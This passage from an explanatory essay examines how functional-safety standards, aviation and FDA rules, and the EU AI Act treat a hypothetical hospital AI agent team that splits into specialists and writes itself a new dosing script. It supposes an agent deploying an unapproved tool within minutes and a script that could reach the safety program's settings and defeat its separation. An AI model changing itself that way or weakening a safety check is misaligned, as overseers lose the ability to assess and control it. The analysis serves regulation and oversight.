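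Both entries are also narrower than their names suggest. Braband and Schäbe explain that the standard treats AI and reconfiguration as responses to a fault in the control system. They argue that an AI doing the system's main work is a feature of the system rather than a response to a fault. The split arguably counts as dynamic reconfiguration, since it follows two failures. Neither entry clearly covers an agent that writes itself a new tool.

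Other parts of the standard apply to both changes. The 61508 Association expects tests for every identified mode of operation and for the transitions between modes. The developer could define the split team as a mode, then test it and the switches into and out of it. It could not do this for the script, which did not exist yet. The script would count as a modification, and the 61508 Association (2023) expects records of the justification and approval for every modification.

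Timing is a further obstacle. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that learning during operation is inconsistent with conventional safety standards wherever it can affect safety. Each change needs an impact assessment and renewed verification before the system goes back into operation, but the script was in use within minutes.

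Braband and Schäbe suggest a less restrictive approach, in which a system need only be statistically predictable. Assessors would set aside part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for the AI's errors. A record of failure-free use can support a claim that the AI stays within that share, and they put the minimum at 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand installations would accumulate 3 million hours in about four months. But Braband and Schäbe require all the copies to be similar and to work in similar environments. If each hospital's team had saved different scripts, the hospitals' hours could not simply be added together.

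### Keeping the changing part away from the safety function

A joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed AI in safety functions in TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). As a technical report, it gives guidance and sets no requirements. It classifies AI by its effect on a safety function and gives an example of where learning in use is acceptable. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition.

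| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and can make decisions automatically | No |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but makes no automatic decisions, as in some diagnostics | No |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | Possible |

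Suppose the safety function in the hospital is a conventional program that blocks any dose above a safe maximum. If the program reads patients' weights from records that the team can edit, the team is at level C at best. If it gets weights and limits from a source the team cannot change, the developer could argue for level D, and the team could then learn in use. A script with access to the program's settings would defeat this separation between the team and the program. Even if the separation holds, the program would not catch a dose that was wrong but below the maximum.

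TR 5469 also has notes on applying the tables in IEC 61508 to AI. The entries for AI and dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions. The note on dynamic reconfiguration contrasts changes such as those in a robot whose weights change as it learns with regular updates that people manage through a set process. For planned changes, the report suggests that developers list the foreseeable triggers during development and write a protocol for changing the model. The orchestrator's rule about two failures would be easy to include in such a list.

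A successor is in preparation as a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. In a text updated in July 2026, Lundteigen describes the work of turning the report into a formal standard as still in progress. The 2010 ratings continue to apply until that work is finished.

### Freezing what the system has learned

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that finish learning before approval. The developer trains, verifies and freezes the model, and every aircraft then runs the same version. EASA still expects developers to decide what data to record in service so that they can continue to assess safety. They can use this data to train a new version, but that version also needs approval.

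Freezing fixes what a model has learned, which keeps the model in use the same as the one assessed. But the split and the script don't change any weights. If the hospital's team ran on an aircraft, a rule that covered only the weights would not apply to either.

Ordinary aviation rules would apply to the script, because new software on board changes the aircraft's approved design, and under EU rules even a minor design change needs approval. It is less clear whether they would apply to the split. If the approved design included the orchestrator, the template for specialists and the rule that triggers them, the split would be part of that design, much like an autopilot's change of mode. If the orchestrator wrote the specialists' instructions afresh each time, the approved design would not contain the text that determined their behaviour.

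### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and can later make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on devices that use AI recommends three parts:

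- a description of the modifications, including whether they happen automatically or by hand and whether they apply to all devices or only some
- a modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for updating devices
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each modification and of their combination.

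The guidance recommends that modifications be limited in number, specific, verifiable by the manufacturer and within the device's intended use. If a modification fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the modification.

Such a plan could include the split. Its description would give the trigger, the template and the return to a single fixer. Its protocol might require the split team to correct 500 past errors with no more mistakes than the single fixer makes. This test could take place before release because the template already exists.

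The script is harder to include. A plan that said "the fixer may write new tools" would be too vague to verify. A narrower plan might allow only scripts that read records without changing them, and require each one to be tested on known cases before its first use. This would limit the scripts' direct effects, but another agent may still act on a wrong result. For example, if the script ignored kidney function, it could report a correct dose as an error, and the fixer might then change the dose. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept a class of tools as a specific modification.

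In 2019 the FDA observed that the AI-based devices it had authorised until then typically used algorithms locked before sale, but some authorised devices already adjust themselves. In May 2023 the agency cleared the iLet, an insulin pump system whose algorithm starts from the user's body weight and adapts its dosing to that person over time. The clearance shows that a regulator can accept adaptation in a high-stakes use. It is a weak precedent for a system that writes new code, because the iLet changes the dose within an algorithm that the FDA reviewed.

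### Reassessing after a large change

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The amount of code changed is irrelevant, so even a one-line change could qualify.

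Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn in use is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That description must explain how the system will stay compliant. The rule resembles the FDA's plan. The split would qualify if the provider had documented it well.

Nobody planned the script, so it meets the first condition for a substantial modification. If it works correctly, it may affect neither the system's compliance nor its purpose, and then no reassessment is necessary. If it makes the system less accurate, it may be a substantial modification, and the hospital would already be using a system that needed a new assessment. The Act does not require anyone to classify a change that the system makes by itself before the change takes effect.

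Three other articles apply while the system is running:

- Article 12 requires automatic logs that help to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. The log would therefore need to record the script and its first use, not only the corrected doses.
- Article 14 requires that people can understand, monitor and override the system, and can stop it in a safe state. A stop button connected only to the original fixer would not be enough after the split.
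- Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the script's mistakes entered the records and the team later used those records as examples, that would be such a loop.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

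*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that IEC 61508 is not a harmonised European standard, so following it does not give a product a legal presumption of conformity, although a manufacturer may use it to support a declaration that the product conforms.

### Changes that fit none of the categories

Many of these rules depend on whether a system "learns", which is unclear when its weights stay fixed. An engineer could say that the hospital's team learned nothing because its language model has not changed, while a nurse who saw it handle a case on Tuesday that it could not handle on Monday would probably say that it had learned. The AI Act mentions "adaptiveness" in its definition of AI and links it to self-learning, but does not specify whether a saved tool or note counts. If it does not, Article 15's rule on feedback loops and Article 43(4)'s explicit exemption may both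 fail to apply, although the Act's general definition of substantial modification still excludes changes that the provider planned.

A second uncertainty is how precisely a provider must describe a change for it to count as determined in advance. For a split from a template, the provider can give the exact configuration. For a tool, it can give only limits, such as no writing to records, no network access and a required test. These limits could be enough if the assessment covers the mechanism that enforces them, but not if the assessor has to judge the tool itself.

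Who is responsible for the change is also unclear. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Here the system made the change, in response to the hospital's data and under permissions that the provider designed. Responsibility seems to fall more naturally on the provider, since it chose to let the fixer save scripts. But if a hospital administrator had widened the fixer's access the week before, the provider could reasonably object. Article 96 calls for Commission guidelines on substantial modification, which could address such cases.

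### How strict the limits should be

The IET explains that strict limits are needed mainly because each change to a safety system requires engineers to check for side effects on connected systems and on the people who use them. Engineers put great effort into making these systems work correctly from the start, and the IET therefore considers constant change neither desirable nor practicable. It advises applying existing standards where possible, justifying equivalent principles where not, and keeping AI out of areas that affect safety if neither can be done.

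But strict limits delay repairs, including those needed when the system's surroundings change. TR 5469 gives the example of a replacement sensor with a different voltage, and acknowledges that retraining is not always feasible once a model is in service.

Whether a system should repair itself immediately or wait for approval depends mainly on how often unreviewed changes do harm and how soon somebody notices. Suppose the hospital's team makes 100 corrections a day, a known fault makes 0.2 percent of them wrong, and approval of a repair takes 90 days. Waiting leads to 18 wrong corrections. If the team repairs itself at once, a good repair leads to none over the same period, but a bad one makes 4 percent of corrections wrong, for a total of 360. Self-repair then does less harm on average only if fewer than 5 percent of repairs are bad. If the hospital detects a bad repair after nine days and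 restores the old version, the total for a bad repair falls to about 52, and self-repair does less harm on average if fewer than 34 percent of repairs are bad.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a known fault is usually less dangerous than an unknown one because staff can watch for it. The calculation also assumes that the hospital can detect a bad repair, which it is least likely to do when the errors are rare and severe. The case for strict limits is much stronger at safety integrity level (SIL) 3 or 4 than for a team that corrects invoices, because the failure rates permitted at those levels are too low to check by watching the system for a few weeks.

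Lundteigen recalls that in the 1980s many engineers doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems, which until then had used simple electrical relays. They thought software was harder to understand, could hide faults for years, and was too easy to change. Programmable controllers eventually became normal in safety systems, which suggests that today's objections to self-changing systems need not be permanent.

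But engineers accepted the new controllers along with tight restrictions on how people program them. Lundteigen describes a controller made by ABB. Safety programs written in one of its languages may not contain loops, and its software will not load a program that breaks certain rules. A hospital could likewise block any script that writes to records, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether the English instructions that the orchestrator writes for a new specialist are safe to load.
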